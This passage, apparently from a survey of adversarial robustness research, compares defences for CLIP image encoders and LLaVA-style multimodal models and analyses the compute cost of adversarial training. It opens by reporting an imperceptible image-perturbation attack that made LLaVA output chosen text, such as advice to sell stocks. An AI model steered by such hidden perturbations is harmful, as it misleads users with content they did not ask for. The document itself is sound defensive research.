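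An attacker can also choose what the model writes. Schlarmann and colleagues made LLaVA produce a chosen text, such as advice to sell stocks, in all 150 attempts. They used 10,000 steps of APGD and perturbed the images by at most 2/255, which is too little for a user to see.

### TeCoA: matching attacked images to class captions

The earliest of the main remedies is TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It freezes the text encoder and adversarially trains the image encoder on ImageNet, with the usual classification loss:

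$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x+\delta)}}.$$

If the image shows a beagle, the attack moves its embedding towards the caption of another ImageNet class, and the weight update moves it back towards the beagle caption. The text embeddings already suit the task, so training doesn't have to start with a random final layer. Mao and colleagues report an average gain of more than 31 points in robust accuracy over undefended CLIP across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

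Schlarmann and colleagues identify two ways this loss can damage the encoder. One is that it compares images only with the captions of ImageNet's classes, so nothing in the loss preserves distinctions that those classes don't cover. When they trained ViT-L/14 with TeCoA at 2/255, clean accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.2% on ImageNet but fell from 77.9% to 50.1% on a dataset of car models.

Cosine similarity also does not depend on the length of an embedding, so the TeCoA loss would stay the same if training doubled the length of one image's embedding and halved another's. But LLaVA's language model receives the embeddings without normalisation, so it could get inputs quite unlike those it was trained on.

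### FARE: keeping the original features

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), the alternative that Schlarmann and colleagues propose, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy $g_0$ of the original image encoder and trains $g$ to give the attacked image the embedding that $g_0$ gives the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \big\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

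The attacker is free to leave the image unchanged, so a low loss also means that clean images keep nearly their original embeddings. DeACL uses a similar idea for contrastive models. For any text embedding $u$, Schlarmann and colleagues prove that

$$\big|\cos(g(x),u)-\cos(g_0(x),u)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|g(x)\|_2,\,\|g_0(x)\|_2\big)} .$$

For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, its similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.1. This limit holds even for captions not used in training, a protection that TeCoA lacks.

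FARE could use any images, but Schlarmann and colleagues chose ImageNet to compare it directly with TeCoA. They trained both methods for two epochs with ten-step PGD, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ViT-L/14, with robust accuracy measured by the same two APGD attacks as before.

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
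|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

At the same training budget, FARE keeps about 7 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA on the other datasets. FARE trained at 4/255 also beats TeCoA trained at 2/255 on all three averages for these datasets. TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it uses in training. When both methods are trained and tested at 4/255, TeCoA's robust accuracy on ImageNet is 44.3% and FARE's is 33.3%.

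FARE's half-point lead at 4/255 in the last column depends on one dataset, PCAM. It consists of tissue images in two classes, and without an attack all the encoders score about 50%, which is chance. Under attack, FARE still scores 50.2% and TeCoA scores 44.0%, probably because FARE gives nearly every image the same label. Without PCAM, the two averages are 31.0% and 30.9%.

### AdvFLYP: keeping the original task

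Xing and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's pre-training more closely. TeCoA matches every beagle to the same sentence, whereas in pre-training each image had its own caption. Their method, AdvFLYP ("adversarially finetune like you pretrain"), uses a million image-caption pairs from LAION and the contrastive loss that CLIP was pre-trained with. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between attacked image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss is

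$$L_{\text{AdvFLYP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The contrastive loss has two terms, one that rewards finding the right caption for an image and one that rewards finding the right image for a caption. For example, the model might have to match a photograph of a beagle to "Max at the beach last summer" among 256 captions. The attack perturbs all the images in the batch together to raise this loss.

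The full version of AdvFLYP adds two penalties, one on the embeddings of attacked images and one on their probabilities of matching each caption. Both penalise differences from the current encoder's output for the clean image and from the original encoder's output for the attacked image. In the ablation, the embedding penalty mainly preserved clean accuracy, and the probability penalty mainly improved robustness.

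Xing and colleagues trained every method on ViT-B/32 with two-step PGD at 1/255. The table gives average percentage accuracy over 14 datasets. PMG-AFT is TeCoA with a penalty on the probabilities.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0 | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.0 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 | 16.6 | 2.5 |
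| PMG-AFT | 54.3 | 33.9 | 17.0 | 2.3 |
| AdvFLYP, basic | 54.3 | 34.9 | 19.0 | 4.2 |
| AdvFLYP, full | 55.8 | 37.7 | 20.4 | 4.0 |

Xing and colleagues also average the results of PGD-10, AutoAttack and CW, an attack with a different loss. Full AdvFLYP averages 38.39% robust accuracy at 1/255, 21.69% at 2/255 and 5.93% at 4/255. Averages over attacks can mislead, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. TGA-ZSR, another method in the comparison, averages 25.4% at 1/255, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.07%.

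FARE was about as robust as TeCoA in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, but it does much worse here, where the training attack was weaker and the encoder smaller. It has the highest clean accuracy of the fine-tuned encoders, which suggests that the light training changed it too little. The table therefore doesn't show how AdvFLYP would compare with FARE if both trained against a stronger attack. Results from different papers often aren't comparable because there are two usual attack settings. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) uses both, with two steps at 1/255 (following TeCoA) and ten steps at 2/255 (following FARE).

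### Captions or web images?

AdvFLYP differs from TeCoA in its images, text and loss. Xing and colleagues ran several further experiments that help separate the effects of these differences, all with ViT-B/32 and AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Training images | Text | Loss | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | One sentence per class | Classification | 32.2 |
| ImageNet | One sentence per class | Contrastive | 31.2 |
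| ImageNet | One sentence per class | Classification, both penalties | 33.9 |
| ImageNet | A generated caption per image | Contrastive, both penalties | 36.9 |
| Web | The original caption | Contrastive, both penalties | 37.7 |

The contrastive loss doesn't help when images of the same class share a sentence, perhaps because it then treats two beagle images in one batch as a mismatch. Individual captions account for about 3 of the 3.9 points between the last three rows, and web images for less than 1. By these figures, the captions appear to matter more than the web data, which Xing and colleagues emphasise. The captions came from a separate image-text model, Qwen2.5-VL, so they also brought in outside knowledge.

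Increasing the web data from 100,000 to a million pairs raised full AdvFLYP's robust accuracy from 31.8% to 37.7% and its clean accuracy from 53.7% to 55.8%. Training the text encoder as well lowered both accuracies. These results cover only attacks on images. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP also needs a text encoder that resists altered text.

Adversarial fine-tuning reduces CLIP's accuracy under natural distribution shifts. With full AdvFLYP, clean accuracy fell from 33.3% to 22.4% on ObjectNet and from 29.7% to 13.3% on ImageNet-A. The losses were smaller on renditions (65.1% to 60.4%) and sketches (39.5% to 37.1%). PMG-AFT lost about as much on all four sets, so keeping the pre-training task, as AdvFLYP does, did little to prevent the losses.

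### From classification to captions and questions

FARE's advantage on clean images carries over to multimodal language models. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's image encoder with FARE and TeCoA encoders trained at 4/255 and left the rest of the model unchanged. On the captioning dataset COCO, the CIDEr score on clean images was 102.4 with FARE, 88.3 with TeCoA and 115.5 with the original encoder. Under attack at 4/255, the scores were 40.9, 35.3 and 3.1 respectively. On the question-answering dataset VQAv2, FARE was again better on clean images (68.3% against 63.2%), but TeCoA was slightly better under attack (31.7% against 30.5%).

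Both encoders also stopped this targeted attack every time at 4/255, with a modest loss of caption quality. AdvFLYP's classification results may not carry over as easily to use with a language model. Its loss and penalties use only an embedding's direction, so the embedding's length can drift, as in TeCoA, and the language model might need retraining to use the new encoder.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) made a larger comparison in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They built versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B around encoders with different amounts of adversarial training. The FARE and Sim-CLIP encoders had only brief adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. Neither method needs labels, and both keep the features close to CLIP's. The AdvXL encoders had adversarial pre-training on web-scale image-text pairs, followed by adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. The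 AdvXLCLIP encoders skipped the ImageNet stage.

The tests used two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, and the attacks were run on 500 images from each. The main attack was 100-step APGD against one correct answer per image. A stronger version, APGD-Ensemble, used several correct answers and repeated the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where earlier attacks had failed. The table gives average CIDEr for captions and average accuracy in per cent for questions.

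| Encoder | Captions: clean | Captions: APGD, 4/255 | Captions: Ensemble, 8/255 | Questions: clean | Questions: APGD, 4/255 | Questions: Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 26.1 | 10.1 |
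| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 70.7 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 35.3 | 21.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is better than FARE and Sim-CLIP in every column. All three use the ViT-L/14 architecture, so model size doesn't explain the difference. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on web-scale image-text pairs, while the other two were trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet images, and it also had far more adversarial training. The result supports large-scale adversarial pre-training as a whole, but doesn't show how much each part contributes. The gap would also widen if the language model had extra training to suit the AdvXL encoders but not the two fine-tuned ones.

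Malik and colleagues attribute the advantage to training on images and text together and argue that scaling up training on images alone is not enough. Their image-only example is ViT-B/16, which is smaller than the other encoders and was trained only on ImageNet. A fair test would need an image-only encoder trained adversarially at web scale.

There is better evidence that ImageNet fine-tuning can harm these models. AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H are the same size and differ mainly in that stage. On clean images, the average caption score was 100.0 without fine-tuning and 82.9 with it. Under APGD-Ensemble, the scores were 44.2 without it and 32.9 with it. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, clean accuracy was 42.3% without fine-tuning and 21.0% with it. An encoder can classify ImageNet without learning to read, so one that scores higher on robust classification may be worse at captioning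 and answering questions about images.

### Training the language model on attacked images

Malik and colleagues adversarially trained LLaVA's language model and the layer connecting it to CLIP's image encoder, using three-step PGD at 4/255. With the original CLIP encoder frozen, the average clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under APGD-Ensemble stayed near zero. As in Hua and colleagues' linear probing of ordinary backbones, training only the later layers couldn't make up for an encoder that wasn't robust.

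The same training also improved robustness when it started from AdvXLCLIP-L. Under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, the caption score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, CIDEr fell by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Updating the encoder as well reduced the caption score under attack to 35.1, so Malik and colleagues recommend keeping a robust encoder frozen at this stage.

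## What pre-training saves in training cost

Pre-training can reduce the compute needed for adversarial training by cutting the number of adversarial epochs, by reducing the compute per epoch, or by sharing one long run across many tasks. But the pre-training run also takes compute, and it can take more than all the training it replaces.

### Does pre-training only save time?

*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) argues that pre-training only speeds up training. It studied tasks such as finding objects in photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues report that networks with random starting weights caught up with pre-trained ones on these tasks, even with a tenth of the training data. If the same were true of adversarial training, pre-training would only save compute.

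The adversarially pre-trained network in the 2019 experiment was only 2 or 3 points more robust on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack than early-stopped networks with random starting weights, but it needed five adversarial epochs on CIFAR-10 instead of about 100. The robustness gain was much larger for a vision transformer. A ViT-S with MIMIR pre-training was 27 points more robust on CIFAR-10 than one trained from random weights for three times as many adversarial epochs.

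Robust overfitting also makes longer training a less reliable way to catch up.

### The break-even point

Let $P$ be the cost of pre-training, $F$ the cost of fine-tuning for one task, and $S$ the cost of adversarial training from random weights for one task. For $n$ tasks of the same size, the totals are

$$C_{\text{pre-trained}} = P + nF, \qquad C_{\text{scratch}} = nS,$$

so pre-training is cheaper once $n > P/(S-F)$.

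The compute used in the 2019 CIFAR experiment can be measured in units of one ordinary epoch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. An epoch of PGD-10 training takes 11 units, so 100 epochs from random weights take 1,100 and five epochs of fine-tuning take 55. Downsampled ImageNet has about 1.28 million images of the same size, so one adversarial epoch on it takes about 282 units.

In their experiments on uncertainty, Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained ordinary networks on Downsampled ImageNet for 100 epochs. If their adversarial pre-training also ran for 100 epochs, with a ten-step attack, it used about 28,200 units of compute. It saves 1,045 units on each task, so it breaks even after 27 tasks.

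| Tasks | Random start | Own pre-training | Public backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 28,255 | 55 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 28,750 | 550 |
| 27 | 29,700 | 29,685 | 1,485 |
| 100 | 110,000 | 33,700 | 5,500 |

The cost of the attack cancels out of the break-even point if every stage uses the same attack. With $M$ images in the pre-training set, $N$ in each task's training set, and $E$ for the number of epochs in each kind of run,

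$$n = \frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{E_{\text{pre}}}{E_{\text{scratch}}-E_{\text{fine}}} = 25.6\cdot\frac{100}{95} \approx 27.$$

Halving the pre-training epochs or doubling the size of each task's dataset would halve this number. The formula counts training runs, so a developer who tries nine hyperparameter settings on each of three datasets has already done 27.

Ordinary pre-training takes much less computation, about 2,560 units for the same 100 epochs, but five adversarial epochs are too few to make the resulting network robust. If the network needed 40, as Mo and colleagues used for their transformers, pre-training would save 660 units per task and break even at four tasks. This is only an illustration, because nobody ran that experiment with the 2019 network.

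For a developer who downloads a public backbone, $P$ is zero, and even for a single task the training cost is a twentieth of that from random weights. The saving is smaller if the backbone is larger than the network the developer would otherwise train, or if it needs larger images. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, enlarged CIFAR images from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels to suit ImageNet transformers, giving each image 49 times as many pixels.

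### How long an attack step takes

An attack step takes less time than a training step, so counting passes overstates the time that attacks add. Zhao and Bagchi timed 40 epochs of training a Swin-B on Caltech256 with one A100 GPU. Ordinary full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours. With PGD-7 it took 13.50 hours, which is 6.0 times as long, compared with the 8 times expected from counting passes.

Their timings can be split into time spent on the attack and time spent on the weight update. Full fine-tuning took 810 minutes with PGD-7 and 231 minutes with FGSM. PGD-7 uses six more attack steps per batch, so each step adds about 96 minutes over the whole run. Subtracting one step from the FGSM time leaves about 135 minutes for everything else, almost exactly as long as ordinary fine-tuning took. An attack step therefore takes about 0.7 times as long as an ordinary training step.

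The same calculation for linear probing gives 97 minutes per attack step and 43 for everything else. Freezing the backbone makes the weight update about three times as fast but does not speed up the attack. Linear probing therefore takes only 11% less time than full fine-tuning with PGD-7, but 40% less with FGSM, where the attack is a smaller part of the total.

### Robust backbones without labels

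Freezing the backbone saves far more time if fine-tuning needs no adversarial attack, which was the aim of AdvCL. Fan and colleagues measured 5.6 seconds per epoch for ordinary linear probing of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 136.1 seconds for adversarial full fine-tuning. Over 25 epochs, linear probing takes a little over two minutes and adversarial full fine-tuning takes about 57, or 24 times as long.

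Pre-training takes much longer. The last column of the table gives the number of CIFAR-10-sized tasks at which pre-training plus ordinary linear probing takes less total time than 200 epochs of supervised adversarial training for each task.

| Adversarial pre-training | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total hours | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 69.6 | 200 | 3.9 | 2 |
| RoCL | 123.2 | 1,000 | 34.2 | 9 |
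| ACL | 126.8 | 1,000 | 35.2 | 10 |
| AdvCL | 377.9 | 1,000 | 105.0 | 28 |
| Three pretext tasks | 6,979.6 | 150 | 290.8 | 77 |

AdvCL is slow partly because of its extra views and second attack. A supervised backbone takes 27 times less compute to produce and is just as quick to fine-tune. Fan and colleagues point out that pre-training can happen in advance, so a user may care only about fine-tuning time, but AdvCL has no advantage there either. The reason to use AdvCL must therefore be missing labels or better accuracy.

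Fine-tuning with less compute also produces a less robust model. In AdvCL's transfer from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, ordinary linear probing gave 25.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 34.7% for adversarial full fine-tuning. The break-even figures do not account for this drop in robustness.

Masked pre-training also reduces the compute per epoch, by processing only some of the image patches. Each step of MIMIR, the method of Xu and colleagues, takes two passes, one for the attack and one for the update, but on only a quarter of the patches. As a rough estimate, an epoch of MIMIR takes half as much compute as an ordinary supervised epoch, so 800 epochs take about as much as 400 ordinary ones. Without masking, they would take about as much as 1,600. The estimate leaves out the small decoder.

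On ImageNet, 100 epochs of one-step adversarial training take about as much compute as 200 ordinary epochs, and 300 epochs with a two-step attack take about as much as 900. MIMIR pre-training therefore triples the compute needed for the shorter recipe and increases it by almost half for the longer one. A developer who needs only one ImageNet classifier uses more compute in total but gets higher accuracy.

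### Ordinary training first, then a few adversarial epochs

Pre-training can also save compute on a single task if epochs of ordinary training replace some of the adversarial ones. In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) trained a WRN-28-10 on clean CIFAR images for 200 epochs, then adversarially fine-tuned it on the same images for ten.

The learning rate in these ten epochs starts low, rises for a few epochs and then falls quickly. The low start is meant to preserve what the network has already learned, and the quick fall is meant to leave little time for overfitting. Among six schedules tried for fine-tuning a smaller network, those that kept the learning rate constant for longer led to worse robust overfitting.

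For ImageNet they used a public ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Full adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten adversarial epochs | 88.2 | 51.7 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Full adversarial training | 62 | 20.5 | about 83 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ten adversarial epochs | 68.2 | 23.3 | 8 |
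| ImageNet | Full adversarial training | 68.0 | 45.0 | about 280 |
| ImageNet | Ten adversarial epochs | 69.5 | 43.0 | 32 |

Jeddi and colleagues report an 8- to 10-fold reduction in training time. On CIFAR, this figure appears to exclude the ordinary training, which took about 12.5 hours for the CIFAR-100 network. Including it brings the total to about 21 hours instead of 83, a fourfold reduction. The higher figure is fair when the ordinary model already exists.

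The robustness gains on CIFAR are less convincing. The CIFAR-10 baseline probably overfitted, like the one in the 2019 experiment, and the network trained for ten adversarial epochs scores about 5 points lower than Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network of the same architecture. Early stopping also saves time, because the best epoch comes about halfway through a 200-epoch run.

On ImageNet, the short run was 2 points less robust than full adversarial training even in the original comparison. Singh and colleagues' ViT-S kept gaining robustness past 50 epochs, which also suggests that ten epochs are too few.

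Starting from a better ordinary model made up for some of this. When Jeddi and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 that had also been trained on a billion-image collection, the same 32 hours of fine-tuning gave 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy. This is better than full adversarial training on ImageNet alone, though they measured robustness only with PGD-20. Singh and colleagues found no such benefit from the far smaller ImageNet-21k.

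### Adversarial Evolution Training

*Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less drastic version, Adversarial Evolution Training (AET), which replaces only the first 10 to 30 of 100 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones. On a ResNet-50, an ordinary epoch took 19.25 seconds and an epoch of PGD-20 training took 123.85 seconds, so AET saves 8 to 25% of the total training time.

If an adversarial epoch takes $r$ times as much compute as an ordinary one, replacing a fraction $s$ of the adversarial epochs with ordinary ones saves a fraction $s(1-1/r)$ of the training compute. The saving can never exceed $s$, so replacing 20 of 100 epochs saves at most 20%.

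The table shows what happened to accuracy on the test images. The time savings beyond 30 epochs follow from the same two epoch times.

| Ordinary epochs out of 100 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Time saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5 | 40.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 68.4 | 40.4 | 8 |
| 20 | 68.4 | 40.2 | 17 |
| 30 | 68.1 | 40.1 | 25 |
| 40 | 67.1 | 39.1 | 34 |
| 50 | 64.0 | 36.8 | 42 |
| 60 | 62.1 | 35.1 | 51 |

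Wang and colleagues don't name the attack used for this table. In a separate comparison under AutoAttack, AET with 20 ordinary epochs changed robust accuracy by +0.5 points on CIFAR-10, −0.4 on CIFAR-100 and −2.3 on MNIST. It raised clean accuracy by nearly 2 points on both CIFAR datasets. AET therefore seems to save some time with little or no loss of robustness on CIFAR, but it doesn't seem to make networks more robust.

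All of these networks have fairly weak robustness. Standard adversarial training reached only 36.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about 10 points less than Luo and colleagues' ResNet-18. The results also come from the final epoch, when robust overfitting may have lowered the baseline. Wang and colleagues did not test AET on ImageNet because they lacked the compute.

A late start leaves fewer adversarial epochs and a lower learning rate, as in Ngnawé and colleagues' delayed runs, so the fall in accuracy from 40 ordinary epochs onwards doesn't necessarily mean that long ordinary training is harmful. Jeddi's method gives the adversarial stage its own learning-rate schedule, which may be why it works with so few epochs.

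AET networks became robust within a few epochs of the switch, or about ten for a ViT-S. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network only having to refine features it has already learned. Their theoretical argument is weaker because it assumes that the loss in the last epoch is no higher than the average over all epochs, even though the early ordinary epochs are easier than the adversarial ones. If 99 ordinary epochs had a loss of 0.1 and one final adversarial epoch had a loss of 2, the average would be 0.12, which would not be a useful guide to the loss under attack.

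The quick recovery also contrasts with Ngnawé and colleagues' experiment on Cars, where a sudden switch to the full budget at epoch 12 destroyed what the network had learned. A sudden switch may work on CIFAR-10 but not on a harder task, because CIFAR-10's ten classes are easy to distinguish. Epsilon-Scheduling avoids the sudden switch and saves about as much as AET. With a seven-step attack, its 12 ordinary epochs out of 50 reduce the number of passes by 21%.

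### Catastrophic overfitting

Using fewer attack steps can save much more, but one-step training can fail through catastrophic overfitting. FGSM takes a single full-size step, which works if the loss keeps rising along that step. But training can also lower the network's training loss by curving the loss surface so that the step overshoots.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss on an image is 0.2 without an attack, rises to 3 when the perturbation reaches half the budget, and falls back to 0.2 at the full budget. FGSM takes a single step to the full budget, where the loss is 0.2, so training has nothing to correct. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches the peak after two steps. A network that behaves like this on most images looks robust during FGSM training but has almost no robust accuracy under PGD.

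Wong and colleagues reduced the risk by combining their random start with a step of 1.25 times the budget, clipped to the permitted range. GradAlign, a later method, compares the gradients at the image and at a random point $x+\eta$ nearby. Its penalty is

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big).$$

In the example, the gradient reverses halfway through the budget, so the penalty would be high. Computing the penalty takes extra gradients, which use up some of the time that FGSM saves.

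### One-step attacks in fine-tuning

Catastrophic overfitting seems to be less of a problem when the starting weights are already robust. Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on Caltech256 with plain FGSM at 8/255, and its accuracy under PGD-10 fell almost to zero by the end. They then fine-tuned a Swin-B that had been adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet at 4/255. The table gives the Swin-B's highest accuracy under PGD-10 during 40 epochs, in per cent.

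| Budget | Full: PGD-7 | Full: FGSM | Linear: PGD-7 | Linear: FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 64.5 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 71.3 |
| 8/255 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 53.4 | 52.3 |
| 16/255 | 34.5 | 24.5 | 31.1 | 27.2 |
| 24/255 | 2.9 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 11.9 |

With full fine-tuning, catastrophic overfitting began at 12/255, above the budgets in common use. With linear probing, it did not occur even at 32/255. FGSM was still less effective than PGD at these large budgets, but because the attack was weaker, not because training collapsed. As the budget grew, FGSM's perturbations became less similar to PGD's.

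Zhao and Bagchi suggest that methods that train few weights are more stable because they limit how far the features can change. Random starts and GradAlign did not help at 8/255. GradAlign gave the same average robust accuracy as plain FGSM and took 51% longer.

Across five datasets and four fine-tuning methods, adversarial training with FGSM took about a quarter of the time of training with PGD-7. For Swin-B, using FGSM instead of PGD-7 lowered average accuracy under PGD-10 by 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255, but raised clean accuracy by 0.35 and 1.21 points. ViT-B's robust accuracy fell slightly more, by 1.85 points at 8/255. On Dogs and Flowers, the average loss under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, was at most half a point, so the FGSM models' robustness was not limited to PGD-10.

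The evidence is strong for these two backbones, but the comparison with random weights changes both the architecture and the initialisation. Every backbone was adversarially pre-trained, so the results don't show that FGSM is safe after ordinary pre-training. Adversarial pre-training does not guarantee that FGSM is safe either, since catastrophic overfitting occurred after adversarial MAE pre-training in the MIMIR experiments.

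Reducing the compute used for fine-tuning hardly affects whether a developer should pre-train a model. In the CIFAR example, five FGSM epochs would take 10 units instead of 55, which lowers the break-even point only from 27 tasks to 26. The reduction matters much more to a developer with a free pre-trained backbone, whose total compute falls by more than four fifths. If one-step training also worked reliably from random weights, 100 epochs would take only 200 units, and pre-training with PGD-10 would need 149 tasks to break even.

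### Fewer attack steps or fewer trained weights?

Robust Linear Initialization trains the final layer on attacked images before fine-tuning the whole network on them, so a faster attack saves time in both stages. Zhao and Bagchi tried all four combinations of PGD-7 and FGSM on Dogs. Using PGD instead of FGSM in both stages raised accuracy under PGD-10 by only 0.08 points at 4/255 and 1.22 points at 8/255, but training took 749 minutes instead of 182, about 4.1 times as long (their text gives 4.2). The most robust combination at both budgets was FGSM for the final layer followed by PGD for the whole network, which took 465 minutes.

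The choice of which weights to train mattered much more on Dogs, as these results at 4/255 show. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-10.

| Fine-tuning method | PGD-7: robust (%) | PGD-7: minutes | FGSM: robust (%) | FGSM: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 39.3 | 397 | 41.3 | 113 |
| Linear probing | 69.0 | 352 | 69.0 | 69 |
| Robust Linear Initialization | 64.6 | 749 | 64.6 | 182 |

Linear probing with FGSM was the fastest method and tied for the most robust, presumably because the backbone had already learned these breeds from ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, full fine-tuning with FGSM reached 57.6% robust accuracy in 235 minutes, while linear probing with PGD-7 reached 35.2% in 733 minutes. When the new images differ this much from the pre-training data, a developer with a robust backbone and little compute gets better results by using fewer attack steps than by freezing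 the backbone.

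## Comparing starting points, and the alternative of more data

Most studies of pre-training compare a few backbones on a few datasets, and each study uses its own training recipe, so their results can't be combined into a ranking. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 public backbones under the same adversarial fine-tuning. With long fine-tuning, the best starting point was an ordinary supervised network, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a robust model needs a robust backbone.

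### The benchmark

The benchmark covers 1,440 trained classifiers, one for each combination of 40 backbones, two losses, three fine-tuning methods and six small datasets. The datasets cover everyday objects (Caltech101), aircraft variants, car models, flowers, pets and satellite images of land use, and each has 1,020 to 6,922 training images. The losses are plain adversarial training and TRADES with $\beta = 1$, both using ten-step APGD at 4/255. The fine-tuning methods are full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs.

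Each classifier was tested on clean images, on common corruptions, and against AutoAttack under the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms. These five tests gave 7,200 measurements in all. The main ranking uses the Borda score, which gives a classifier one point for each classifier ranked below it in each of the 30 pairings of dataset and test. A second score is the sum of the 30 accuracies, and dividing it by 30 gives the average accuracy used below.

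These are some of the results for 50 epochs of full fine-tuning with TRADES. Places are out of 80 because each backbone appears once per loss.

| Place | Backbone | Pre-training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ConvNeXt-B | Supervised, ImageNet-22k | 66.0 |
| 2 | CoAtNet-2 | Supervised, ImageNet-12k, then 1k | 62.5 |
| 4 | ConvNeXt-B | CLIP, web images and captions | 64.7 |
| 6 | EVA02-B | Masked images, ImageNet-22k | 58.7 |
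| 8 | Swin-B | Supervised, ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 60.2 |
| 9 | ConvNeXt-B | Adversarial supervised, ImageNet-1k | 55.4 |
| 10 | ConvNeXt-B | Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 54.7 |
| 38 | ViT-B | MAE, ImageNet-1k | 36.4 |
| 79 | ViT-B | DINO, ImageNet-1k | 17.8 |

The best robust backbone ranks ninth, but all eight configurations above it learned from more images than ImageNet-1k contains. The ordinary ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet-1k ranks just below it, with average accuracy less than a point lower. The ranking is therefore little evidence against adversarial pre-training itself, because it included no backbone adversarially pre-trained on a larger dataset.

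Five architectures were pre-trained on ImageNet-1k with both ordinary and adversarial supervision, which allows a closer comparison. The robust and ordinary small transformers are both DeiT-S. Figures are average accuracies in per cent after 50 epochs.

| Backbone | TRADES: ordinary start | TRADES: robust start | Plain: ordinary start | Plain: robust start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7 | 55.4 | 48.0 | 45.9 |
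| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0 | 49.0 | 47.3 | 35.4 |
| ViT-B | 41.7 | 30.9 | 37.7 | 25.8 |
| DeiT-S | 22.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 | 37.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6 | 32.8 | 26.3 | 39.3 |

The robust start scores higher in five of the ten comparisons and lower in the other five, sometimes by more than 10 points in either direction, so neither kind of pre-training has a general advantage here. However, each average includes results on clean and corrupted images, so a robust backbone could score higher under attack and still have a lower average.

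Larger ordinary datasets don't help reliably either. Replacing ImageNet-1k with ImageNet-22k raised ConvNeXt-B by 11.2 points with TRADES but lowered ConvNeXt-T by 1.8 and ViT-B by 11.0.

### Short fine-tuning and linear probing

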